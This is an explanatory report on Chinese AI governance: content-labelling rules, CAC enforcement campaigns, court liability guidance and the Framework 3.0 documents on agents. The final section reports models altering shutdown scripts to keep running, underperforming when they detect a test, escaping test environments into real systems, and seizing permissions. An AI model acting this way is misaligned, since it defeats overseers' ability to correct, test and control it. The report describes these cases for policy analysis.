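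A rise in the number of entries could mean Chinese AI systems were failing more often, journalists had become more interested in them, or the software was finding more articles in Chinese. Official incident reports could help distinguish between these explanations if the CAC published even yearly totals by type and severity. The totals would still miss failures that companies did not notice or did not have to report.

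## How does the labelling rule work, and what has it caught?

The labelling rule has produced much more published enforcement than the duty to report incidents has. Since the rule took effect on 1 September 2025, the CAC has announced action against a group of apps, tens of thousands of social media accounts and three ByteDance products. Most of the published cases involve people who passed off invented scenes, faces or voices as real, or companies whose tools did not add a proper label. None involves a model that deceived its developer or acted without permission.

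### Who has to label what

The labelling measures, in AGORA's archived translation, divide the work between four groups:

- A company that offers a tool for generating content adds the labels when the tool makes something.
- A platform that spreads content checks what people upload and marks anything it identifies as AI-made.
- An app store asks developers whether their app offers generative AI and, if it does, checks their labelling materials.
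- A user who posts AI-made content declares it and uses the platform's labelling function.

The company that provides the tool must put an implicit label in the data of every file. It must add an explicit label only if its service might confuse or mislead the public. The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, gives typical examples, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music creation, and tools that turn text into pictures or video. Its list ends with any other service that generates or significantly alters content, so few public tools are likely to be exempt. If users can download or export the result, the exported file needs an explicit label too.

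Under an exception in Article 9 of the measures, a user can ask for a copy without the explicit label, for example to use a picture in a film. The company may agree if its service agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file.

### What people see or hear

Under the standard, a written or spoken label must contain either "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", plus the Chinese for "generated" or "synthesised". The phrase "AI生成" ("AI-generated") is enough.

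| Medium | Form of the label | Where it goes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small raised mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side |
| Sound | A spoken notice or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable place in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
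| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening picture, and optionally later | The same 5%, for at least 2 seconds at normal speed |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view, and optionally later | The same 5% |
| Chat window or similar interface | Words | Beside the content, or at the top, bottom or in the background | Always visible, in a legible font and colour |

In a video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high. Audio can be labelled with a short-long, short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI". A company can satisfy the standard with this rhythm alone, although most listeners presumably wouldn't know what it meant.

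The minimum for video is also low. A viewer who skips the first two seconds of a ten-minute video may never see the tool's label. The only visible warning is then the platform's notice beside the video, if there is one.

### What the hidden label contains

The implicit label is a line of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, recording or video. Software can find it by searching for a field whose name includes "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The field has seven entries.

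| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-made content, 2 for possible and 3 for suspected AI-made content |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose service made the content |
| ProduceID | That company's unique number for this piece of content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from that company |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that spread the content |
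| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

The tool that first writes the label enters its own company as both producer and propagator, and a platform later adds its own details. A file may contain only one label, with space for only one platform. When a video moves to a second platform, that platform will probably have to overwrite the first one's name. The label would then show where the video began and which platform had it last, but not the platforms in between.

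Image formats store metadata in different ways. On 28 August 2025, four days before the rule took effect, TC260 therefore issued a guide on how to write the label into JPEG, PNG, GIF and several other formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

### What a platform does with an upload

Article 6 of the measures sets out a sequence of checks for platforms. The platform first reads the file's metadata. If it finds an implicit label identifying the content as AI-made, it places a clear notice near the content to tell viewers.

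If the content has no implicit label but the user has declared it AI-made, the platform tells viewers that it *may* be. The weaker wording is a little odd, since people usually know how they made a video, but the platform has only the user's word for it.

If the user has declared nothing but the platform detects an explicit label in the picture or some other trace of AI generation, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-made. In all three situations, the platform also writes its findings, its name and a content number into the metadata.

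Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a video of a bridge collapsing in a flood. The app puts "AI生成" in the corner and an implicit label in the file. The user plays the video on a laptop, films the screen with a phone so that the corner is out of shot, and uploads the recording to a video platform. The phone has created a new file, so the platform finds no implicit label. The platform asks whether the video contains AI-made content, and the user does not declare any.

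Whether the video gets a label now depends on the platform's detection software. If the software detects that the water moves unnaturally, the platform tells viewers it suspects AI and enters a 3 in the metadata, though it may still not know whose app made the video. If the software detects nothing, the video goes out without an AI label.

The result would have been different if the user had behaved differently:

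| What the user uploads | What the platform finds | What viewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| The app's original file | Implicit label | The video is AI-made |
| A copy the app supplied without a visible label, under Article 9 | Implicit label | The video is AI-made |
| The phone recording, with a declaration | The user's declaration | The video may be AI-made |
| The phone recording, without a declaration | Traces of AI | The platform suspects that the video is AI-made |
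| The phone recording, without a declaration | Nothing | Nothing |

The rule therefore works best for users who don't want to deceive anyone. Neither the measures nor the standard sets a minimum detection rate, so a platform with poor software can follow every step and still miss a lot of AI-generated content. They also set no limit on false alarms, and the measures give the owner of a genuine flood video no specific way to challenge a notice marking it as suspected AI.

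### Enforcement since September 2025

The CAC began with apps, moved on to accounts, and then made labelling part of a wider campaign against the misuse of AI.

| Date of announcement | Target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Apps that did not label properly | Corrections, removals from app stores and closures; no number of apps |
| 12 February 2026 | Accounts posting unlabelled AI content | 13,421 accounts penalised, more than 543,000 items removed |
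| 28 April 2026 | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, all owned by ByteDance | Warnings, orders to correct, and penalties for the staff responsible |
| About 2 May 2026 | Accounts posting unlabelled AI content | More than 98,000 accounts removed |
| 6 July 2026 | First stage of the AI campaign, including poor labelling | More than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts dealt with, more than 6 million items removed |
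| 2 September 2026 | Second stage, on harmful AI content | More than 2,400 sites and apps and 49,000 accounts dealt with, more than 5.61 million items removed |

Regulators first acted less than three months after the rule took effect, going by the date in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that they summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps and set deadlines for corrections.

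TechNode (2026) reported the February figures. The violations behind the 543,000 items included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents, as well as missing labels. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* gives the date of the announcement and describes it as the end of several investigations into platforms.

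The figure of 98,000 accounts is less certain. It comes from the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, and may include the accounts from February.

The two later totals cannot be added to the earlier ones to measure labelling failures. The CAC's July notice, carried by 新华网, lists poor labelling as a target alongside unfiled models, weak filters and poisoned data, and does not break down the results. In the September notice, carried by 中国网, the CAC describes seven groups of typical cases, none of which is about missing labels as such. They include fake disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities, rewritten classic novels and violent cartoons for children.

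The campaign seems to have changed what some companies do. According to the July notice, Huawei's app store added a special check of generative AI filings and labels, which puts the duty of app stores into practice. By September, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had stepped up their compliance with the labelling rules, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). That description is the CAC's own and includes no figures for how many labels were missing before or after.

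### The case against ByteDance's apps

The ByteDance case is the most significant one for AI developers because the CAC named the products. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that recent CAC inspections found three apps failing to label AI-made content effectively: Jianying, a video editor known outside China as CapCut; Maoxiang, or Catbox, which lets people create AI characters and talk to them; and Jimeng AI, or Dreamina, which makes images and videos. The CAC said the apps had broken the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and on labelling.

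Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC announced these measures "without giving details", so it is unclear whether anyone paid a fine, whether the apps left out the visible labels, the hidden ones or both, and how many files were affected.

Even so, a failure in a tool like Jianying matters more than a failure by one of its users. If Jianying exports videos without an implicit label, the first check fails on every platform where people post them, and the platforms have to depend on honest users and detection software. By correcting the tool, ByteDance could fix more videos than removing thousands of accounts would.

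### How many labels are missing?

The CAC's totals count what officials and platforms removed, but not how much AI content carries a proper label. Measuring compliance would require a sample of AI-made posts, including those nobody caught. Penalties could rise because more people broke the rule or because officials looked harder. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the year's tougher enforcement partly to the labelling requirements, which would favour the second explanation.

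The closest measure of missing labels comes from a separate scheme for short videos, which the CAC launched in May 2026. In about two months, the main platforms corrected or added labels more than 1.275 million times, removed over 241,000 videos and acted against more than 21,000 accounts, according to a CAC notice carried by 新华网.

But the notice does not mention AI. Its examples are scenes that people staged and presented as real, such as a single father delivering meals with his child and a Bentley driver rescuing a stranded bride and groom. The figures show that wrong and missing labels are common on Chinese video platforms when labelling depends largely on the person who posts. They do not measure how often AI tools fail to add a label automatically, which should be less common.

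A label can also be present and have little effect. In October 2026, the newspaper Workers' Daily published a commentary titled *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* ("Why do 'AI-generated' labels still fail to stop false information?"). It discusses a wave of videos in which poor, AI-generated boys called "Xiaohai" wept as they described growing up with a single parent. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some travelled alone by train to visit. The commentary is based on a television report rather than a study of how viewers respond to labels, but it identifies a problem that better compliance would not solve.

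### How a label gets lost

The labels the standard requires are easy to remove. A video needs a visible label for only two seconds at the start, so trimming the opening can remove it. An image has its label at an edge or in a corner, where it can be cropped out. Neither edit requires special software, and a person may make either one without meaning to hide anything.

The implicit label survives cropping only if the editing software copies the metadata into the new file. A screenshot or screen recording normally doesn't include it. Text is even harder to track, because someone who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a post copies only the words.

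A digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, could survive some of these changes. The measures encourage companies to add one, but the standard does not require it. Leaving watermarks optional keeps compliance costs low and lets any platform read the same label, but it also makes the label easier to lose.

The label can also be forged. Its metadata is ordinary text, so a person with the right software could enter another company's name. The first reserved entry can hold a digital signature, and the standard gives an example that uses a hash, a short string calculated from the data. If someone changes the label, the string should no longer match. This protection is optional, and it works only if a forger cannot calculate a new string, so the company normally needs to use a secret key. It also doesn't prevent deletion, because deleting the whole label removes the signature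 too.

Article 10 bans people from maliciously deleting, altering, faking or hiding labels, and from supplying tools for doing so. The ban gives officials grounds to punish someone they have caught, but it doesn't help a platform recognise a file that arrives with no label.

Some AI-generated content may never have had a label. The measures apply to companies that provide online services, so a person who runs an open-source model on a home computer has no provider to add one. That person must still declare the content when posting it, and the platform must still check for traces of AI generation.

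### What a label can tell an investigator

An intact implicit label is useful evidence of where a file came from because it names the company whose service made the content and gives the unique number the company assigned to that item. The CAC's March 2025 statement on the measures, reposted by zgm.cn, lists two technical purposes for labels: alerting people, and supervision and tracing. Article 12 tells companies to share label information to help prevent and fight crime, which is clearer in the Chinese text in 国家互联网信息办公室's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法* than in the English translation.

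The label does not show why a model produced the content. It has no entry for the model's name or version, the user's instructions, or the tools the model was using. A file in which a chatbot falsely claims to have run a safety test would carry the same label as an honest report. If an AI agent deletes a folder, there may be no new file to label.

Tracing could still help people find the cause. Suppose users of several apps receive files from AI assistants with the same dangerous error in a medicine's dosage. Each complaint looks like an isolated mistake. If the implicit labels all name the same producer, investigators know which company to ask, and the company can use the content numbers to look up the files. Its records might then show that every file came from one version of a model and that none of the users had asked for anything unusual, which would suggest a fault in the model rather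 than misuse.

Investigators can trace content through its label only if the label survives and the company keeps records that match the content numbers. The labelling measures require six months of logs only for copies supplied without an explicit label, and they do not specify what a company must record about the model's behaviour. The label may also name the business offering the service to the public rather than the developer of the underlying model. Investigators would then have to ask that business whose model it used.

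A platform also can't tell from a correct label whether the model that made the file was working properly, so something else has to prompt an investigation. In the dosage example, a patient or doctor first has to notice the error and complain. The label can then help investigators connect that complaint to others and find the company responsible sooner.

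## How are the rules enforced, and against what?

The CAC enforces its labelling rule with the same mostly mild tools it uses for its other AI rules. In the published cases, officials usually told a company to fix a problem or took its product offline. The known prison sentences were for using AI to produce pornography for profit, a long-standing crime.

### From a summons to a prison sentence

The table lists the main measures, roughly from mildest to harshest.

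| Measure | Main legal basis | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Summons to talks | Cybersecurity Law | No payment |
| Warning or order to correct | Article 21 of the Interim Measures | No payment |
| Removal from app stores | The CAC's rules on mobile apps | No fixed period |
| Suspension of the service | Article 21 of the Interim Measures, if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious | No fixed period |
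| Fine for not filing an algorithm | Algorithm recommendation provisions | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| Fine for the worst breaches of cybersecurity duties | Amended Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for an organisation, 1 million yuan for an individual |
| Fine for mishandling personal data | Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
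| Criminal prosecution | Criminal Law | Life imprisonment, in the worst cases of producing obscene material for profit |

The Interim Measures contain no fine of their own. Article 21 refers officials to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other laws. Where those laws have no penalty for the breach, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the problem and, if necessary, suspend the service.

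The amended Cybersecurity Law sets a new maximum fine of 10 million yuan, according to Inside Privacy. A fine that size could put a start-up out of business, but it would have little effect on a large developer like ByteDance, which would probably lose more from a few weeks without its app in the app stores.

A 2025 campaign by the Shanghai CAC shows how an office escalates its measures. According to *China TMT*, a newsletter by the international law firm Bird & Bird, the office found five websites with problems such as a missing security assessment or a function for ghostwriting academic papers. Because these were first offences, it imposed no penalty, but had the sites take down the functions and advised them on how to file. It also rechecked 26 sites that it had previously told to remove generative AI functions, and penalised three sites that refused to correct their problems. App stores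 removed 54 apps under the office's guidance.

The three penalties were the Shanghai office's first under the Interim Measures, which had taken effect more than two years earlier. Shanghai has one of the country's largest concentrations of AI companies, so the office had plenty of services to supervise. It seems to have preferred to get companies to file rather than punish them for not filing.

### How a case begins

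Many cases begin with a campaign, in which the CAC chooses a type of problem and its local offices and the large platforms look for it over several weeks or months. Local offices also run their own campaigns, as Shanghai's did.

Officials do not pursue all unfiled services equally. Yin and colleagues, who advise companies on these rules, expect a sweep to target an unfiled service mainly if it has many users or generates illegal content. A small unfiled chatbot that attracts no complaints may therefore stay online for a long time. Operating without filing is harder for an app, because app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it, but a website can avoid that check. Users can also report a service through the CAC's complaints section for AI.

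Officials can also inspect a provider without waiting for a complaint. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, the provider must cooperate and, on request, explain:

- where its training data came from, how much there is and of what types
- the rules it gave to the people who labelled the data
- how its algorithm works.

The provider must also supply "necessary" technical and data support. This could plausibly include the logs of a model that had behaved strangely, so an inspector who knew what to ask for could learn a lot. But officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and Article 19 does not require them to publish their findings.

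The published inspections involved simpler questions. For example, anyone could check the labels in ByteDance's apps by exporting a file. Police inspectors went further in 2026 but published only general conclusions.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC's campaigns against AI misuse belong to an annual series called Qinglang, or "clear and bright". The 2025 campaign began in April. By late June, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The CAC then turned to AI-made rumours and vulgar content, and planned a technical monitoring system and standard rules for penalties. In November it reported on accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures and sell goods. Platforms had removed over 8,700 items and acted against more than 11,000 accounts.

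In 2026 the CAC first ran a month-long clean-up around the Spring Festival that covered AI misuse, among other things (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026). The main campaign began on 30 April and was to last four months. Its targets included disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature, and "digital swill", the CAC's term for low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values. Officials also planned to check whether large models had registered and had proper safety reviews (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). The CAC coordinated the campaign with the Ministry of Public Security, and it also covered fraud and apps that violate privacy or intellectual property (The Next Web, *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*,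 2026).

By early July, officials had dealt with 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) also mentions the removal of nine open-source datasets. These are notable despite their small number because a dataset can affect every model trained on it.

The figure of 14,000 products is four times the 2025 figure, and both cover roughly the first two months of a campaign. There were far more AI products in 2026, and the CAC has not explained what counts as one product, so the increase doesn't mean that AI services broke the rules four times as often. One company's 50 slightly different agents, for example, could have counted as one product or as 50.

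Most of the cases that officials describe individually are about content. In June 2026, for example, the CAC penalised several accounts for using AI to invent stories about the armed forces. It objected that the stories misled the public and damaged the military's image (Jiang, 2026, *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*).

### The Alien Chat prosecution

Alien Chat was an "emotional companionship" app in which users talked to AI characters. Two developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, created it in 2023. They connected the app to a foreign model instead of training their own, as Cao (2026) reported in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*.

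Police detained the two in April 2024 after finding explicit content in the app's chat histories. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. HaystackID's *When AI becomes accomplice*, a newsletter from a legal evidence company, puts the revenue at more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), or roughly 150 yuan per paying user.

Prosecutors charged Wang and Li with producing obscene material for profit. Under Article 363 of the Criminal Law, this crime carries up to three years in prison, three to ten years in serious cases, and ten years to life in the most serious. The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years and the other to 18 months. According to the OECD's *AI Chat App Developers Convicted for Generating Obscene Content in China* (2026), whose summary is AI-written, the court found that they had deliberately changed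 the model's instructions and that these changes directly enabled the illegal output.

Both developers appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court began hearing the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to get expert opinions on technical questions, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) attributes this account to Zhou Xiaoyang, a defendant's lawyer. The convictions were therefore not final at that point.

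The legal dispute is about how far developers are responsible for what a model writes. MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) reports that the appeal court was considering whether to appoint recognised experts to explain the technology. Their evidence could matter a lot because the developers did not write the explicit text. A foreign company had trained the model, users typed the messages it answered, and the developers' main contribution was the instructions they gave the model.

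An expert could test how much those instructions mattered by sending the same messages to the same model with and without them. The lower court's finding would look strong if the model wrote explicit text only with the instructions, and weaker if it also did so without them, though the developers would still have sold access to the result. The judges would also have to decide what the developers intended, because instructions meant to make a character more affectionate could have made the model more explicit than they wanted.

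If the lower court is right, the model did what its developers had set it up to do, and this is a case of misuse. If the appeal court instead found that the explicit output was an accident, it would have to decide whether developers can be guilty of a crime for failing to prevent unintended behaviour. That ruling would matter much more to other AI companies.

In another, simpler pornography case, a former game programmer called Zheng and his team modified a model to get around its safety controls, then used it to make obscene images and videos for profit. OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of images and says a court in Zhejiang convicted six people. There was less room for doubt about who produced the material because Zheng's team chose what to make.

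### When is a provider at fault?

People harmed by an AI service can also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 24 articles on how judges should handle disputes involving AI. According to the lawyer Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the document is a policy that creates no new law but carries considerable authority with the courts.

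Under Article 3, the provider or developer is generally liable only if it was at fault, unless another law sets a stricter rule. In practice, the person suing usually has to prove fault. Judges should consider how the AI system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and what risks it posed, along with what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the result. Zhao explains that the court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with heavy liability while the technology is young.

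Physical products come under different rules. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily, gives the example of a self-driving car, which can directly injure someone. Product liability applies to the car, so the injured person has to prove that it was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless. Judges assess the defect partly by the system's ability to learn on its own and the user's control over it. Sun contrasts such products with generative AI, which mainly produces information. If an AI agent deleted a business's files, the business would therefore probably have to prove fault.

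Article 7 sets out when a chatbot provider is liable for output that damages someone's reputation or privacy. The person affected must notify the provider and include initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider fails to act promptly, for example by stopping the output, it is liable for the harm. If a user deliberately provoked the output, the user is liable too. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, argued that providers cannot predict every prompt or review every answer, but can act once they know of a problem. Cheng Zijiao (2026) quotes this reasoning with approval in a Beijing News commentary, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*.

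A lawsuit in Hangzhou had already tested a similar approach. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong address for a campus. The chatbot said it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the provider had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users about mistakes. It dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

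In another case, however, a court held a provider responsible after its model invented a criminal charge, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily. The newspaper also reports that the committee of senior judges who reviewed the draft wanted to restrain AI companies' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, the legal scholar Fang Jianzhong (2026) welcomes the articles but thinks the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions are still hard to apply. Article 3 supports this criticism because it lists factors without specifying how much weight a judge should give each one.

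### Is it safer to record failures or to hide them?

Several of the articles give companies reasons to keep good records. If a party refuses without good reason to produce documents or electronic data it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence is unfavourable to that party. Cheng considers this important because developers and platforms hold the algorithms and operating data, while the injured person often has nothing. In copyright cases, a developer who denies infringement must provide evidence of where the training data came from, how the training worked and how the model operates, as China Youth Daily reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026).

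Records can also show that a company was careful. Under Article 3, judges look at the steps it took to prevent harm, which are hard to prove without test results and maintenance logs. Yin and colleagues similarly advise that audit reports, training records and internal messages can help reduce a company's liability when the government inspects it.

One article directly rewards disclosure by letting judges find a developer of free, open-source code not liable if it has publicly explained the code's functions and security risks. This exemption doesn't cover a company that sells access to a closed chatbot. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) adds that, in open-source cases generally, judges should consider the type of licence, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed.

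Other incentives discourage companies from looking for problems and recording them. Under Article 7, a provider's liability for a false statement about someone begins when that person complains, so the article gives it no reason to look for such statements earlier. A company's records can also help the person suing it. If an internal log shows that engineers knew for months about an agent that deleted files, a judge could easily find the company at fault for not fixing it. A company that never investigated might look careless, but it would be harder to prove what it knew.

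The rule on withheld evidence only partly solves this problem. It works best when a company has a relevant record and the other side knows enough to ask for it. A company that deletes its logs early, or never creates them, is harder to catch. Cheng also wonders whether carmakers will hand over complete accident data, and expects the rule's value to depend on how firmly courts apply it.

The articles probably encourage companies to document their safeguards more than their failures. They give a company that sells a closed model little reason to publish a failure nobody else has noticed. Even when a company produces its records in court, the judge and the other party receive them, but the CAC may never see them.

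The court's policy on crime may make honest developers slightly less afraid to be candid. Under Article 2, judges should punish deliberate crimes committed with AI severely but treat innovative work in research and applications with caution. The crimes listed in the articles include fraud, defamation, stealing personal data and spreading obscene material, according to People's Daily Online's *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026). All of these involve a person using AI to commit the crime.

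### The published cases by violation

The table sorts eleven actions that officials announced or the press reported between November 2025 and September 2026. Each announcement, local campaign or prosecution counts once, under its main violation, however many accounts or websites it covered. The table excludes national campaign totals that mix several violations.

| Main violation | Actions | Number and share |
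|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Alien Chat; Zheng's image business; false military stories; the CAC's September 2026 notice on harmful AI content | 4 (36%) |
| Missing filing or safety assessment | Shanghai's 2025 campaign; two chatbot sites in Jiangsu; an AI chat app in Sichuan | 3 (27%) |
| Missing labels | A group of apps in November 2025; accounts in February 2026; three ByteDance apps in April 2026 | 3 (27%) |
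| Fraud or deceptive selling | Accounts impersonating public figures in November 2025 | 1 (9%) |
| Personal data | None | 0 |
| The system's own behaviour | None | 0 |

The percentages are rough because they depend heavily on how cases are counted. The September notice describes seven groups of cases about harmful content. If each group counted separately, forbidden content would account for 10 of 17 actions, or 59%. Some cases also fit more than one row, such as the Sichuan app, which had neither the required assessment nor proper labels.

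A bigger problem is that officials chose most of these cases for publication. The CAC calls them "typical cases" and uses them to show companies and users what it will punish, so they tend to be easy to explain and to match the current campaign. The table has no personal data cases, for example, although the 2026 campaign targeted privacy violations and officials very probably handled some. The shares are therefore evidence of what officials publicise, not of how often each kind of violation occurs.

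The closest case to the last row is the Hangzhou chatbot that promised to pay 100,000 yuan, but that was a private lawsuit over a false answer, and the provider won. Neither the Interim Measures nor the Cybersecurity Law makes it an offence in itself for a model to deceive its developer or act without permission. Officials could punish a company only for the consequences of such a failure, such as a data leak or an illegal text, so the published case would probably appear in another row.

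## Do the newer documents on agents and loss of control create a duty to report?

None of the new documents so far appears to require a company to tell the government when its own model deceives testers or breaks out of a test environment. Chinese officials wrote a good deal about AI agents and loss of control during 2026, including descriptions of models that do these things. But the most detailed documents are non-binding guidance, and the binding ones call for reviews and assessments in advance, not reports of failures.

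| Document | Whom it binds | Who must report, and when | Whether the public sees reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | There are none |
| TC260's report on agent safety, spring 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | There are none |
| Policy opinions on agents, May 2026 | Probably no company directly | No known duty | There are none |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Universities, research institutes and companies | A project goes to an ethics committee before it starts | No sign of publication |
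| Companion-service rules, in force since July 2026 | Providers of AI companions | Providers assess safety at launch, after major technical changes and at set user numbers | No sign of publication |
| Industry ministry's safety benchmark, begun July 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | No announced plan to publish scores |
| Regulator's warning on loss of control, September 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | There are none |
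| US-China channel for AI incidents, agreed September 2026 | The two governments, politically | One government would warn the other of a serious incident | Neither has promised publication |

### What Framework 3.0 describes

TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped draft it, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

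The preface of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a shift from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. TC260 also warns that models have begun to optimise themselves and speed up their own progress, and it calls for vigilance over whether the technology will move faster than people can foresee or control.

One entry in the list of risks, "behaviour deviating from expectations", is almost a definition of an alignment-relevant failure. To complete a task, a model may break rules, acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

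TC260 adds three examples:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some exploited a flaw in the test environment to escape it and broke into real systems outside, in order to raise their test scores.

The last example closely resembles the July 2026 intrusion at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. TC260 names no company, credits the examples to "relevant industry reports", and cites no report that a company made to the Chinese authorities. The drafters may also have seen confidential reports, but the examples they chose were publicly available.

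Agents have their own part of the list, which sorts their risks into four groups:

| Group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | An attacker steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it too much authority |
| Reasoning and planning | The agent misunderstands what the user wants, strays from the task or has its goal hijacked |
| Use of tools | Attackers take over or poison a tool, or feed the agent false results |
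| Memory | The agent keeps data it should not, remembers wrongly, or has its memory poisoned or stolen |

An agent that deletes a folder it was told only to tidy would fit the second group. Most of the other entries involve an attacker or a careless owner, but a later entry on cybersecurity describes an agent with a legitimate task that independently forms an intention to attack and carries it out. TC260 thinks this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

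### Grading a risk before anything goes wrong

The framework grades risks by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Developers and regulators are supposed to match their precautions to the grade. Appendix 1 sets out the principles of grading, and Appendix 2 provides a framework for managing the risks of agents.

Under Framework 3.0, an agent that controls pumps at a chemical plant would presumably get a high grade on its first day because of its setting, whereas grading under the Incident Reporting Measures starts from damage that has already happened.

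The CAC could combine the two systems, for example by requiring operators of the highest-graded agents to report unauthorised actions even when they caused no damage. That would take a new rule, since a grade in a guidance document does not by itself create a duty to report.

### What it recommends on monitoring and emergencies

Under the principle of "preventing loss of control", TC260 wants China to build a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response that keeps AI under human control. The principle sets a national goal and doesn't require companies to notify anyone.

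In a state television report carried by 央广网 as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials and experts said companies should have internal rules and emergency procedures for discovering, locating and dealing with problems. Li Yangchun, of the state research institute that helped draft the framework, described three layers of assessment: the company's own, a check by an outside body, and re-examination and spot checks by regulators. A spot check might find a failure the company had not disclosed, but only if the inspector looked in the right place.

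Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails still needs to be put in place.

The proposal closest to incident sharing came from Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who suggested that industry bodies collect cases and pass information about incidents to security firms and the organisations that buy AI systems. If some customers of an agent had lost files, for example, this could alert its other customers. But someone would first have to tell the industry body, and Tang described no obligation to do so. TC260's 2025 emergency response guide does call for reports, but it isn't binding either.

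### How the earlier versions treated loss of control

The framework has covered loss of control from the start. Version 1.0, published in September 2024, said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. Version 2.0, a year later, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and introduced the principle of preventing loss of control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that this version also introduced the grading of risks. CNCERT, which runs two of the channels for reporting cybersecurity incidents, shared formal responsibility for version 2.0 with TC260, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so the people who collect incident reports have already worked with those who write about loss of control. The main change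 in version 3.0 is that some of this behaviour is no longer hypothetical, because TC260 can now point to models that have resisted shutdown or escaped a test.

### The 90-page report on agents

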